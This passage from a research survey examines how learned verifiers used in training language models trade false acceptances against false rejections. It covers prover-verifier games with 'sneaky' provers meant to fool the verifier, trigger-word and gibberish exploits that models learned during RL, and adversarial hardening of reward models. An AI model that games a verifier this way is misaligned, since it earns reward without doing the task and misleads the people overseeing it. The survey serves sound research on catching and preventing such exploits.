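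The easy direction is that no player has a reason to change strategy if the verifier is complete and sound. The helpful prover writes correct solutions that score 1, so it can earn no more. Every incorrect solution scores 0, so the sneaky prover gains nothing by choosing a different one, and writing a correct solution would break its role and earn less. The verifier's loss is already zero.

The other direction starts from an equilibrium in which the verifier's loss is zero. The helpful prover must write a correct solution to every problem, since otherwise it could gain by switching to one. Each of those solutions must score 1, since otherwise the verifier's loss would be above zero. Every incorrect solution must score 0, since otherwise the sneaky prover could gain by submitting it. Completeness and soundness therefore both hold.

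The last of those steps depends on Kirchner and colleagues' assumption that a prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. Under that assumption, if there is a mistake that the verifier would accept, some prover writes it. A language model can produce only some of these mappings. Training might reach a stable point while the verifier would still accept many mistakes that this particular model never writes, and a stronger prover could then find them. A real helpful prover may also be unable to solve some problems at all.

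The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss. This holds if the verifier can be any function, since a perfect judge is then one of the options, but it may not hold for a small neural network. An earlier version of the theorem, by Anil and colleagues, explicitly makes the equivalent assumption that the allowed verifiers include one that is complete and sound. So the theorem shows that soundness and completeness don't conflict when a perfect verifier is available. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models do not match the theorem's assumptions and that training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

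Even in the ideal case, the theorem does not limit false rejections, because a sound and complete verifier may still reject most correct solutions that don't come from the helpful prover.

### What a small verifier loses

Suppose a small verifier cannot tell a correct solution, A, from an incorrect one, B, so it must accept both or reject both. If the helpful prover can write another correct solution, C, that the verifier is able to check, the verifier can reject A and B, and the prover can learn to write C. The verifier is then sound and complete on that problem, although it still falsely rejects A. If there is no such C, either soundness or completeness must fail. A larger verifier that could tell A from B would accept A and reject B.

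Kirchner and colleagues' experiments partly support this. They measured a verifier's size as a share of the prover's pretraining compute and trained new sneaky provers to attack it. A verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable and led to rambling, incoherent solutions. At a thousandth, some attacks still succeeded until the fourth round of the game. At a hundredth, none succeeded after the initial round within 8,000 training steps. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover so similar to the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. The attacks tested only for false acceptances, so they don't measure whether the larger verifiers also accepted more correct solutions.

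*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) proved that the match between equilibria and working proof systems in Anil and colleagues' game also breaks down once the verifier may err. In the counterexample, one input is far more common than the others. The verifier minimises its average loss by getting that input right, which it does by accepting almost everything, including false claims. Hammond and Adam-Day restored the match by letting the two players exchange several messages and by having the verifier minimise the sum of its worst error on true claims and its worst error on false ones. Developers usually train on average loss, so an equilibrium gives them less assurance than the original theorem suggests.

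### Shrinking both errors by repetition

Interactive proofs do not need a nearly perfect verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day give the standard definition, under which a proof system is valid if its worst-case error rates on true claims and on false claims add up to less than 1. This means Youden's J must be above zero even in the worst case. That is enough because a verifier can repeat the check and combine the verdicts.

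Repeating a check and taking the majority verdict can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose a check accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones, and repeated checks err independently. Three checks all accept a correct solution with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and exactly two accept it with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%, so a majority of three accepts 97.2% of correct solutions. The same calculation for incorrect solutions, 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, gives 21.6%.

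Pessimistic aggregation rejects a solution if any of the three checks reports an error. It cuts false acceptances much further, to 2.7%, but accepts only 72.9% of correct solutions. More checks can avoid this loss. If a solution passes when at least six of nine independent checks accept it, the verifier accepts 99.2% of correct solutions and 2.5% of incorrect ones. More generally, if the fraction of checks required to accept lies between a single check's acceptance rates for incorrect and correct solutions, both error rates shrink exponentially as the number of independent checks grows.

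These calculations hold in a classical interactive proof because the errors come from the verifier's random choices. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a verifier that has to decide whether two networks have the same structure. It picks a random node in one and asks the prover for the matching node in the other. If the structures differ, a dishonest prover will have no good match for some nodes. Each new random node gives the verifier another chance to catch the prover, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

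A learned verifier's errors depend largely on the solution it is checking. Suppose that 20% of incorrect solutions fool every check, while each check independently accepts any other incorrect solution with probability 12.5%. Suppose also that every check rejects the same 5% of correct solutions and accepts the rest about 95% of the time. A single check still accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones, so checking each solution once would not distinguish this verifier from the verifier with independent errors, but checking each solution repeatedly would.

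| Rule for acceptance | Independent errors: correct / incorrect accepted | Shared blind spots: correct / incorrect accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 90.0% / 30.0% | 90.0% / 30.0% |
| At least two of three | 97.2% / 21.6% | 94.2% / 23.4% |
| All three | 72.9% / 2.7% | 80.8% / 20.2% |
| At least six of nine | 99.2% / 2.5% | 94.9% / 20.0% |

When the checks share blind spots, no number of them brings false acceptances below 20% unless the rule also rejects nearly everything. The minimum would be even higher if a sneaky prover were trained against the verifier, because that training rewards solutions that fool all the checks.

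Existing judges are far from independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine frontier models carried only about as much information as two independent votes, and better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. But in another study they survey, a method that accounts for errors the judges share beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Running one model several times is the easiest way to repeat a check, and probably the most prone to shared errors. Checks that work in different ways, such as running a program and reading its code, should share fewer blind spots.

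### Formal proof checkers as the limiting case

Formal proof checkers are the limiting case of this argument, where checking is exact. In a proof language such as Lean, the prover writes every step in a form that a small program, the kernel, can test against fixed rules. Layout and a confident tone do not affect the verdict. The kernel does not reject a valid formal proof for being unusual, and a sneaky prover cannot get an invalid step accepted by making it look familiar, so there is no trade-off between robustness and accepting valid proofs.

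The remaining errors lie in the statement of the problem. Gupta and Joshi note that the Lean kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement but cannot check whether that statement captures the intended problem. They cite an audit of five benchmarks of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were vacuous, so accepting a proof of them was equivalent to a false acceptance. These statements inflated scores, as did loopholes in the surrounding test software. Other statements were impossible to prove as written, which lowered scores because a prover that has solved the intended problem still fails.

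Translating a solution from ordinary language into formal statements adds errors. One system in the same survey has a model convert answers into formal statements before proving them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepts are correct. A formal checker also cannot judge an English solution directly, so it cannot accept a correct solution that nobody has formalised. And many tasks have no statement precise enough to check. Hammond and Adam-Day assume this about the programming problems they study, where part of the specification is everyday knowledge.

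### What the argument predicts

If false rejections come from limits in the verifier, then more data, capacity or checking time should raise the whole ROC curve. In the three-verifier example, extra resources should turn A into something like C, and a result like B would count against this prediction.

Hammond and Adam-Day's experiment with Python programs gives the prediction some support. The researchers inserted a subtle bug into half of the programs, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each program met its specification. Letting this verifier question a stronger model, GPT-4o, over several messages improved its accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. Because half the programs were correct, accuracy weights the two kinds of error equally, so a rise in accuracy is also a rise in J. A rise in J is weaker evidence than a higher ROC curve.

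Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. This is roughly what one would expect if the main cause were the verifier's limited ability rather than its strictness. The same verifier rejected 68% of incorrect responses from weak models but only 17% of those from the strongest, so a developer has to improve the verifier as the prover improves to keep the trade-off from worsening.

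## The case that false rejections are the cheaper error

If a developer cannot improve a verifier's ROC curve, reducing false acceptances means rejecting more correct solutions. Some researchers argue that this trade-off is worth accepting. The prover can usually replace a wrongly rejected solution, whereas a wrongly accepted one reaches a user or becomes something the model learns to repeat. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, considers both errors undesirable but calls false acceptances "more directly connected to reward hacking", which means earning reward without doing the task.

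### Retrying after a rejection

If the prover can try again, a false rejection means one more attempt. Suppose half of all attempts at a problem are correct. Verifier A from the earlier example accepts 92% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones, so the prover needs 1.64 attempts on average to get one accepted, and 75% of accepted solutions are correct. Verifier B, the hardened version, accepts 80% of correct solutions and 15% of incorrect ones. The prover then needs 2.11 attempts on average, and 84% of accepted solutions are correct. Switching from A to B requires 28% more attempts and lowers the share of wrong answers among accepted solutions from 25% to 16%.

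The odds that an accepted solution is correct equal the odds that a fresh attempt is correct, multiplied by T/F, where T and F are the shares of correct and incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. This ratio is 3.1 for A and 5.3 for B, because hardening reduced T by about an eighth but halved F. For any verifier that already accepts more than half of correct solutions, removing every false rejection would less than double the ratio, whereas reducing F towards zero can keep increasing it.

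AceMath-7B-RM, the strict reward model in Gupta and Joshi's survey, and the more lenient language-model judge have similar J values, but the solutions the reward model accepts are much more likely to be correct. If half of all attempts are correct, 97% of what the reward model accepts is correct, against 71% for the judge. If only a tenth are correct, the figures are 77% and 22%. In that case, the reward model accepts only one attempt in 13, and the judge accepts one in 2.6.

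This arithmetic assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of acceptance, which is doubtful on hard problems. In *Variation in Verification*, by Zhou and colleagues, the verifier cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected about half of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems. That average fits two situations. If the verifier rejects about half of the correct attempts at each hard problem, retries still work, but T has halved, and so have the odds that an accepted solution is correct. If it rejects every correct attempt at half of the hard problems, retries cannot help with those, and the prover continues until the verifier accepts a mistake or the budget runs out.

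Retries therefore help least on the problems where a developer most needs them. They don't help at all for someone who submits a single piece of work, such as a student whose unusual proof the verifier rejects.

### How each error changes a model in training

In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdicts also change the prover. Most studies of wrong verdicts use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The prover writes several responses to a prompt, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all the responses receive the same verdict, none is above or below average, so the group provides no training signal.

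After a false rejection, the model is less likely to write a correct answer in that particular way, but it may find another, whereas a false acceptance trains it towards whatever earned the reward, which may be something it can write on every prompt.

Egashira and colleagues compared the two effects on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute the exact answer, they could corrupt a perfect verifier in chosen ways and still measure each model's true accuracy throughout training. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, and set the difficulty so that both began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with perfect verdicts. They injected random errors, which flipped a verdict with a fixed probability whatever the response contained, and systematic errors, which depended on something in the response.

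| Injected error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random: 20% or 50% of one kind of verdict flipped | Mostly a delay, with a similar final accuracy |
| False rejection: correct answers that contain a common code for displaying formulas | Delay |
| False acceptance: wrong answers close enough to the right number | Plateau |
| False acceptance: any answer that contains "Certainly" | Plateau |
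| False acceptance: any answer that contains "python" | Collapse |

When the verifier rejected a formatting code, the model stopped using the code and learned almost as usual. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only slowed learning. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, so almost every response earned the same reward and learning stalled.

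The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of mostly correct reasoning, while a model rewarded for "python" began writing imitation code and inventing its output. On the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, the second model gave −33.054. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with perfect verdicts.

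Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. For each phrase, they measured how often it appeared before training and its conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. The conditional advantage is positive when those responses are correct more often than the rest of their group. Common phrases led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. The model gradually stopped using rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage, because correct answers seldom contained them.

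This supports the view that false acceptances are the more dangerous error, but it also weakens the case for hardening a verifier by lowering its average rate of false acceptances. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The new verifier made strictly fewer false acceptances on any fixed set of answers, yet training went worse, probably because the rewards pushed the model to err consistently in one direction. A hardened verifier that still accepts one easily learned mistake may give little protection.

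The evidence on false rejections also has a gap, because the models could avoid the systematic ones by changing the surface form of an answer. Random rejections did lasting harm in one case, as Gupta and Joshi report that OLMo ended at a lower accuracy when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

### Random errors and the speed of learning

For purely random errors, there is a theory of which kind costs more. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO with a large group of responses to one prompt. Let p be the probability that the model's response is incorrect, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the verdicts. The average verdict differs by J between correct and incorrect responses, so after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the gap is J/σ. This gap drives the change in p:

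dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, the model makes fewer errors as it trains. If J is zero, its accuracy doesn't change on average, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, random verifier errors change how fast the model learns but not what it eventually learns. The model must already produce a correct response occasionally, because training can only reinforce responses that reach the verifier.

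They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight responses per prompt and five runs per setting. The model began at 12.8% accuracy on a separate set of 594 problems and reached 20.8% with perfect verdicts. At J = 0 it barely improved, to 13.4%, and at J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%. To compare the two errors, they held J at 0.3. Runs in which the verifier rejected 70% of correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones reached 16.0%. Runs in which it accepted all correct responses and 70% of incorrect ones reached 14.6%.

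The gap of 1.4 points amounts to about eight problems. Rad and colleagues connect it to their analysis of late training, in which errors die out faster with a verifier that makes no false rejections. But that verifier did worse. The standard deviation in their formula explains the gap better. Take 1,000 responses, of which 128 are correct, as at the start of these runs. The verifier with only false rejections accepts about 38, all of them correct. The verifier with only false acceptances accepts about 738, of which 17% are correct. The standard deviation of the verdicts is 0.19 for the first verifier and 0.44 for the second, so by the formula early learning is 2.3 times as fast with the first. The real advantage must be smaller, because with the first verifier about three-quarters of groups of eight would contain no accepted response, and the model would learn nothing from them.

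As the prover improves, the advantage shrinks and then reverses. If 900 of the 1,000 responses are correct, the verifier with only false rejections rejects 730, and 86% of those are correct. The other verifier rejects 30, all of them wrong. The standard deviations are equal when half of the responses are correct. In this calculation, random false rejections are therefore less harmful than random false acceptances only on problems that the prover usually gets wrong.

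This crossover may help explain why one study reached the opposite conclusion. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K. They randomly flipped 0% to 50% of each kind of verdict and varied the number of responses per prompt. They report that false rejections hurt more than false acceptances, and that a moderate rate of false acceptances helped.

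The formulas fitted to the results support this conclusion only weakly. For the larger model, the best setting is about 30% false acceptances and no false rejections, but a verifier with about 27% false rejections and no false acceptances is less than one point worse. For the smaller model, the fitted loss in final accuracy is about 14 points when the verifier accepts half of all incorrect responses, and about 10 points when it rejects half of the correct ones.

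With perfect verdicts, the fitted final accuracy is roughly 40% to 53% for the smaller model and 61% to 68% for the larger one, so the direction of each difference agrees with the crossover. The evidence is thin, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran each setting once and warn that the best setting for the larger model needs careful interpretation.

Extra computing can make up for some wrong verdicts. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that extra responses per prompt helped less and less and did not close the gap to a perfect verifier with the same number of responses. But with 64 responses per prompt, the larger model did better under 30% errors of both kinds than with perfect verdicts and only four responses.

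In a third experiment, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems under 25 combinations of false-rejection and false-acceptance rates, each from 5% to 50%. Ten pairs of these settings have the two rates swapped. For example, the model's best average test score was 0.896 with 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, and 0.878 with the rates reversed. The run with more false rejections scored higher in six pairs, lower in three and the same in one. This looks like direct evidence for strictness, though the paper advises against reading it that way.

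This design cannot separate the effects of the two errors. For each group of responses, a program randomly decided whether to introduce false rejections and, separately, whether to introduce false acceptances. If it introduced only false rejections, every test in the group counted as failed, and if it introduced only false acceptances, every test counted as passed. In both cases all the responses received the same reward, so the model learned nothing about correctness. If it introduced both, it reversed every result. Swapping the two error rates changes neither the chance of identical rewards nor the chance of reversed results. The mirrored runs therefore received the same learning signal, apart from the effects of a small penalty for badly formatted answers, and the gaps between them, of up to 2.6 points, are probably due to chance. Gaps of that size are also a reason for caution about the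 1.4 points in Rad and colleagues' experiment, although their figures average five runs.

### Verifiers that score too high or too low

Developers' real verifiers make less regular errors than random flips and trigger words. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) degraded an exact verifier by imitating common shortcuts. Its task uses access-control policies that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the target domain. A model must explain each decision by citing the features that determined it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every smallest set that determines the decision and score any explanation exactly. The paper calls a verifier optimistic if its scores are too high on average, and pessimistic if they are too low.

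The model had four billion parameters and began with a true score of 0.73. The table gives its true score after 150 training steps with some of the verifiers, and lists two scores where there were two training runs.

| Verifier | Tendency | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | Optimistic | 0.67, 0.64 |
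| Checks only whether the explanation omits a needed feature | Optimistic | 0.69 |
| Misreads whether each feature was cited, 5% of the time | Pessimistic | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of the time | Pessimistic | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads 30% of the time | Pessimistic | 0.64 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | Pessimistic | 0.88, 0.84 |

The two optimistic verifiers in the table could not penalise padding, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. In one response it cited eight features when three determined the answer. At the end of one run, the verifier's average score was 0.94, while the true score had fallen to 0.67.

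Arunkumar and colleagues related the damage in each run to the verifier's selection error, or how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, weighted by the share of training steps that gave the model anything to learn from. Per unit of this weighted error, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. A second implementation of the experiment gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an uncertainty interval from 1.0 to 10.5. Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers to "bias pessimistic when forced to choose".

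Without that weighting, the difference largely disappears. Misreading 15% of features reduced true quality about as much as the worst padding did, even though misreading is the kind of error that pessimistic verifiers make. The ratio of 2.3 arises partly because a third to almost half of the steps in the padded runs provided nothing to learn from, which makes the weighted selection error smaller and the damage per unit larger. The check for sufficient features caused a loss in every run, but the loss was 0.22 in the original experiment and only 0.02 to 0.10 in the ten runs of the second implementation.

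The verifier with a missing rule is the most informative pessimistic case. By the end of training it scored explanations 0.31 to 0.38 too low, yet the model did as well as with the exact verifier. GRPO-style training compares responses within a group, so a verifier can score responses too low without hurting training as long as it ranks them correctly. Hardening that rejects some correct solutions to a problem while accepting others disrupts that ranking.

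### When the model cannot write around a rejection

The delays in Egashira and colleagues' experiment were temporary because the model found a form of answer that the verifier would accept. They note that if a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, training there can at best plateau. Ordinary checking software similarly rejects answers that its rules do not cover.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, used language models to identify correct responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Most often, the answer differed from the key only in language, formatting or notation. When Xu and colleagues corrected these false rejections during training, final accuracy rose from 51.82% to 54.46%.

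The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, not a false-rejection rate, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts no incorrect ones, which is close to what Gupta and Joshi report for a rule-based checker on one set of maths problems. If 600 of 1,000 responses are correct, it rejects 60 correct and 400 incorrect ones, so 13% of its rejections are mistakes. If 900 are correct, it rejects 90 correct and 100 incorrect ones, so 47% are mistakes. The checker's rejections therefore become less reliable as the prover improves, even though its error rates stay the same.

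*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on maths answers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. This acceptance rate fell to 78% on a harder set of problems. It was also lower for answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule.

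Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid verifier. Rules check each answer, and a small language model rechecks only the answers the rules reject. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on a group of maths benchmarks after training with the hybrid, against 55.0% with rules alone, and more training did not close the gap. On general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid led by 3.6 points.

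These are lasting losses of two to four points, so the claim that false rejections only delay learning is too strong. They are still much smaller than the collapses from false acceptances. The comparison slightly favors strict verifiers, because the false rejections came from software in everyday use, whereas Egashira and colleagues chose the trigger words for their effect.

Averages over a benchmark may also hide a larger loss on hard problems, where correct responses are scarce. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight responses contains at least one correct response 34% of the time. If the verifier rejects 49% of correct responses, as Zhou and colleagues' verifier did on the hardest quarter of problems, the share of groups with an accepted correct response falls to 19%. The model then has little more than half as many chances to learn from its successes. If the verifier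 rejects every correct approach the model can produce, the model can't learn from any of them.

### Precision, J and errors within reach

Precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is the better guide for choosing a verifier when the prover can retry and the budget covers the extra attempts. The case for using J is stronger in training, because J determines the direction and much of the speed of learning when errors are random. The reward model and the judge have nearly the same J, however. Under Rad and colleagues' formula, the choice also depends on how often the prover is right. A developer who can quantify the harm from each kind of error can use those figures to calculate a threshold.

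Precision and the share of correct answers accepted don't show which errors a model can learn to exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model in their hybrid verifier to judge answers better. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 training steps, the reward it gave began to climb while the true quality of the answers fell, because the prover had learned that a single bracket or a long run of gibberish would be accepted.

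A stricter verifier would have been safer there, and no such collapse occurred with the rules alone. The hybrid was vulnerable because it sent every answer that the rules rejected to a model that the prover could fool.

Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced software tests with language models that predicted whether code would pass. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the tests that the code passed, so false rejections were rare. The smaller judge was less precise, and the model trained with it peaked at an average test score of 0.70, compared with 0.90 with real tests. Its score then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. The model trained with the larger judge reached 0.87. They did only one training run with each judge and caution that the judges differed in more than precision.

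Developers can look for false acceptances before training. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of trick on each verifier, including empty symbols, gibberish and announcements that the answer was correct. The verifiers that wrote out their reasoning before judging were much easier to fool than a type that gives only a verdict. When they used a verdict-only verifier in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the true ones, and the prover did at least as well as with any other verifier on the same data. In that case, lowering false acceptances did not hurt the prover's final performance. However, the small model in the original hybrid, before fine-tuning, accepted empty symbols 24% of the time, and the prover never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their prover was too weak to find the flaw, so a verifier that trains one model safely may fail with a stronger one.

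Occasional use of a trusted check also reduces the harm from false acceptances. Egashira and colleagues alternated their corrupted verifier with a perfect one. In the runs that had plateaued, using the perfect verifier at one step in ten was enough to restore most of the lost learning. In the runs that had collapsed, it took one step in two. Where a developer can run such checks, the main objection to a lenient verifier is much weaker, because the model still gets some reward that it can earn only by being right.

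## What adversarial training does to the acceptance of correct solutions

Researchers who harden verifiers mostly report only how difficult the new verifier is to fool, which leaves open whether its ROC curve has improved. The main studies of adversarial training for verifiers give only partial counts, or none, of the correct solutions accepted before and after training. By contrast, work on hardening image classifiers also reports how the new model performs on unaltered pictures.

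### Harder to fool, by a relative standard

Kirchner and colleagues tested each round's verifier by training new provers to attack it, using three rewards. The first was the reward from the game. The second gave the prover the verifier's score for an incorrect solution and a flat −2 for a correct one. The third gave the prover the verifier's score whether or not the solution was correct.

The first two attacks succeeded when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. The third succeeded when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Over five rounds, attackers needed more and more training steps to succeed.

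The first two attacks are measured against the average score that the verifier gives to correct solutions, so a verifier that marked every solution down by the same amount would be no harder to attack. The rising number of steps is therefore some evidence that the verifiers came to separate correct from incorrect solutions more widely. But the correct solutions behind that average came from a helpful prover that had learned to write for that verifier. The average could be high even if the verifier gave low scores to a fifth of those solutions, or to most correct solutions by other writers.

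In another test, Kirchner and colleagues gave the verifier n solutions to one problem, half of them correct, and checked whether the solution it scored highest was correct. They sampled up to 2,560 solutions to each test problem and kept only the problems with enough correct and incorrect solutions. Verifiers from later rounds picked a correct solution more often. Because half the solutions were always correct, this improvement didn't come from the helpful prover being right more often.

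The rise in scores may still have come from changes in the prover. Each verifier ranked solutions written by the helpful prover from its own round, so later verifiers judged different solutions from earlier ones. If the later provers wrote correct solutions that were easier to recognise, the scores would rise even if the verifier had not improved.

One property Kirchner and colleagues want is high recall on the helpful prover's solutions, meaning that the verifier accepts a high share of the correct ones. They do not report a false-rejection rate for any verifier.

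### Why a good ranking can hide false rejections

Best-of-n accuracy depends only on which solution gets the highest score, so it cannot replace the missing rate. Suppose a verifier gives a high score to one in five correct solutions and scores every other solution, correct or not, from the same lower range. Between one correct and one incorrect solution, it picks the correct one 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). Among 16 of each, the probability that no correct solution gets a high score is 0.8¹⁶, or 2.8%, and even then the top-scoring solution is correct half the time. The verifier therefore picks a correct solution 98.6% of the time.

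When the threshold is high enough to reject every incorrect solution, the same verifier also rejects 80% of the correct ones. A developer who uses it to choose among 32 candidates would barely notice, but someone who submits a single correct solution has a one in five chance of having it accepted.

Even a perfect ranking within each problem would not determine the false-rejection rate, because the training loss only compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose the correct and incorrect solutions score 3 and 1 on an easy problem, and −1 and −3 on a hard one. The verifier ranks both pairs correctly, but with a threshold of 0 it accepts both solutions to the easy problem and rejects both solutions to the hard one. Raising the threshold to 2 removes the false acceptance and lowering it to −2 removes the false rejection, but no single threshold removes both.

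The small penalty that keeps scores near zero discourages score offsets between problems. Kirchner and colleagues also found in early experiments that training went much the same way with cross-entropy, a standard loss computed on each solution separately. Zero may therefore be a tolerable threshold for their verifiers, but they didn't publish the two error rates at zero, which would show whether it is.

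### Training a verifier on corrupted steps

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) comes closest to measuring both errors. A process reward model is a verifier that judges each step of a solution separately. In the paper's method, a generator rewrites a correct step from a reference solution to be wrong, and the verifier judges the result.

The verifier gains a point for each right verdict and loses one for each wrong one. The generator gains a point if its incorrect step passes, gets nothing if the verifier catches it, and loses a point if the rewritten step is still correct. A rule-based program decides whether a rewritten step is still correct by comparing it with the original, for example by checking whether the formulas are equivalent. It also requires the rewritten step to stay close to the original in length and wording. Both models started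 as Llama-3.1-8B and took turns training.

Half of the verifier's training data was unaltered reference steps. The other half was incorrect steps from the current generator and from earlier versions of it, so that the verifier would still detect old errors.

Juneja and colleagues then tested the verifier on part of PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled the steps of maths solutions as correct or incorrect. They report that it had the highest accuracy, precision and recall of the methods they compared. They don't say whether "positive" means a correct or an incorrect step, so it's unclear what these results mean for false rejections, although their notation labels a correct step 1 and an incorrect one 0.

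If correct steps are the positive class, recall is the share of correct steps accepted, so higher recall means fewer false rejections. If incorrect steps are the positive class, recall is the share of errors caught, and it can rise even if false rejections also rise. Verifier A in the earlier example rejects 280 of 400 incorrect solutions and 48 of 600 correct ones. With incorrect solutions as the positive class, its recall is 70% and its precision, the share of its rejections that are right, is 85%. A hardened version that rejects 380 of the incorrect solutions and 60 of the correct ones has a recall of 95% and a precision of 86%, but its false-rejection rate is 10%, up from 8%.

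The choice of positive class matters less when judging whether the ROC curve has improved. Suppose a verifier accepts a share T of correct solutions and a share F of incorrect ones. If correct solutions are the positive class, recall is T, and precision on a given test set increases with T/F. When both precision and recall rise, F has either fallen or grown by a smaller proportion than T. Moving up an ordinary bowed ROC curve increases F by a larger proportion than T, so a verifier with higher precision and higher recall than another must lie above the other's curve. The same argument works with the classes swapped.

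If the result holds, it is an improvement rather than a shift along the trade-off, but there are two reasons for caution. Juneja and colleagues compared their verifier with verifiers from other methods, not with the same verifier before hardening. Gupta and Joshi also cite an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's human labels are wrong, which could hide a small difference between methods.

The false rejection rate for single steps also understates the rate for whole solutions. If a verifier wrongly rejects each correct step with an independent probability of 2%, it finds fault with about 18% of correct ten-step solutions.

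Juneja and colleagues also used their verifier to guide four solver models, which could try each step up to five times. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, the best competing method for training a step verifier, but a plain average of the benchmark scores they list gives a gain of 2.3 points. The gain differed between MATH500, which comes from the same source as the training data, and JEEBench, which does not.

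| Solver | MATH500, ReST-MCTS | MATH500, adversarial | JEEBench, ReST-MCTS | JEEBench, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.6% | 91.4% | 69.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.0% | 91.0% | 68.3% | 73.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 93.2% | 91.4% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.4% | 80.0% | 50.7% | 53.1% |

The adversarially trained verifier outperformed the other verifier in every comparison on unfamiliar problems but in none on familiar ones. The result on familiar problems slightly resembles the accuracy that image classifiers lose on ordinary images after adversarial training, but gaps of less than two points on 500 problems could be chance. The solvers' accuracy is also a poor measure of false rejections, because a solver tries again when the verifier rejects a correct step.

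An example from Juneja and colleagues shows that a better verifier can appear to make more false rejections. A solver had to evaluate (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1. It cancelled x − 1 from the numerator and denominator, substituted 1 and got 5, which they treat as the correct final answer. The ReST-MCTS verifier accepted this solution, but the adversarially trained one rejected it because cancelling at x = 1 amounts to dividing by zero. Anyone who labels solutions by their final answers, as Kirchner and colleagues did, would count this as a false rejection.

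The adversarially trained verifier still missed some errors of the same general kind. It accepted a proof that used Jensen's inequality, a theorem about concave functions, on a function that is concave over only part of the relevant range. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced errors of this type, so the verifier had little chance to learn to catch them.

### Ordinary comparisons before and after hardening

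Open-ended requests have no reference solution to corrupt, so Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used two reward models to look for bad responses. They trained an attacker to write responses that the target model scores highly and the second model scores very low.

To test whether such disagreement indicates poor quality, they treated a third reward model's scores as the true ones. Disagreement was almost unrelated to quality among ordinary responses (a correlation of −0.05) but strongly negatively correlated with it among the attacker's responses (−0.70). They used only the extreme cases, because marking down every response on which the two models disagreed would have penalised many good ones.

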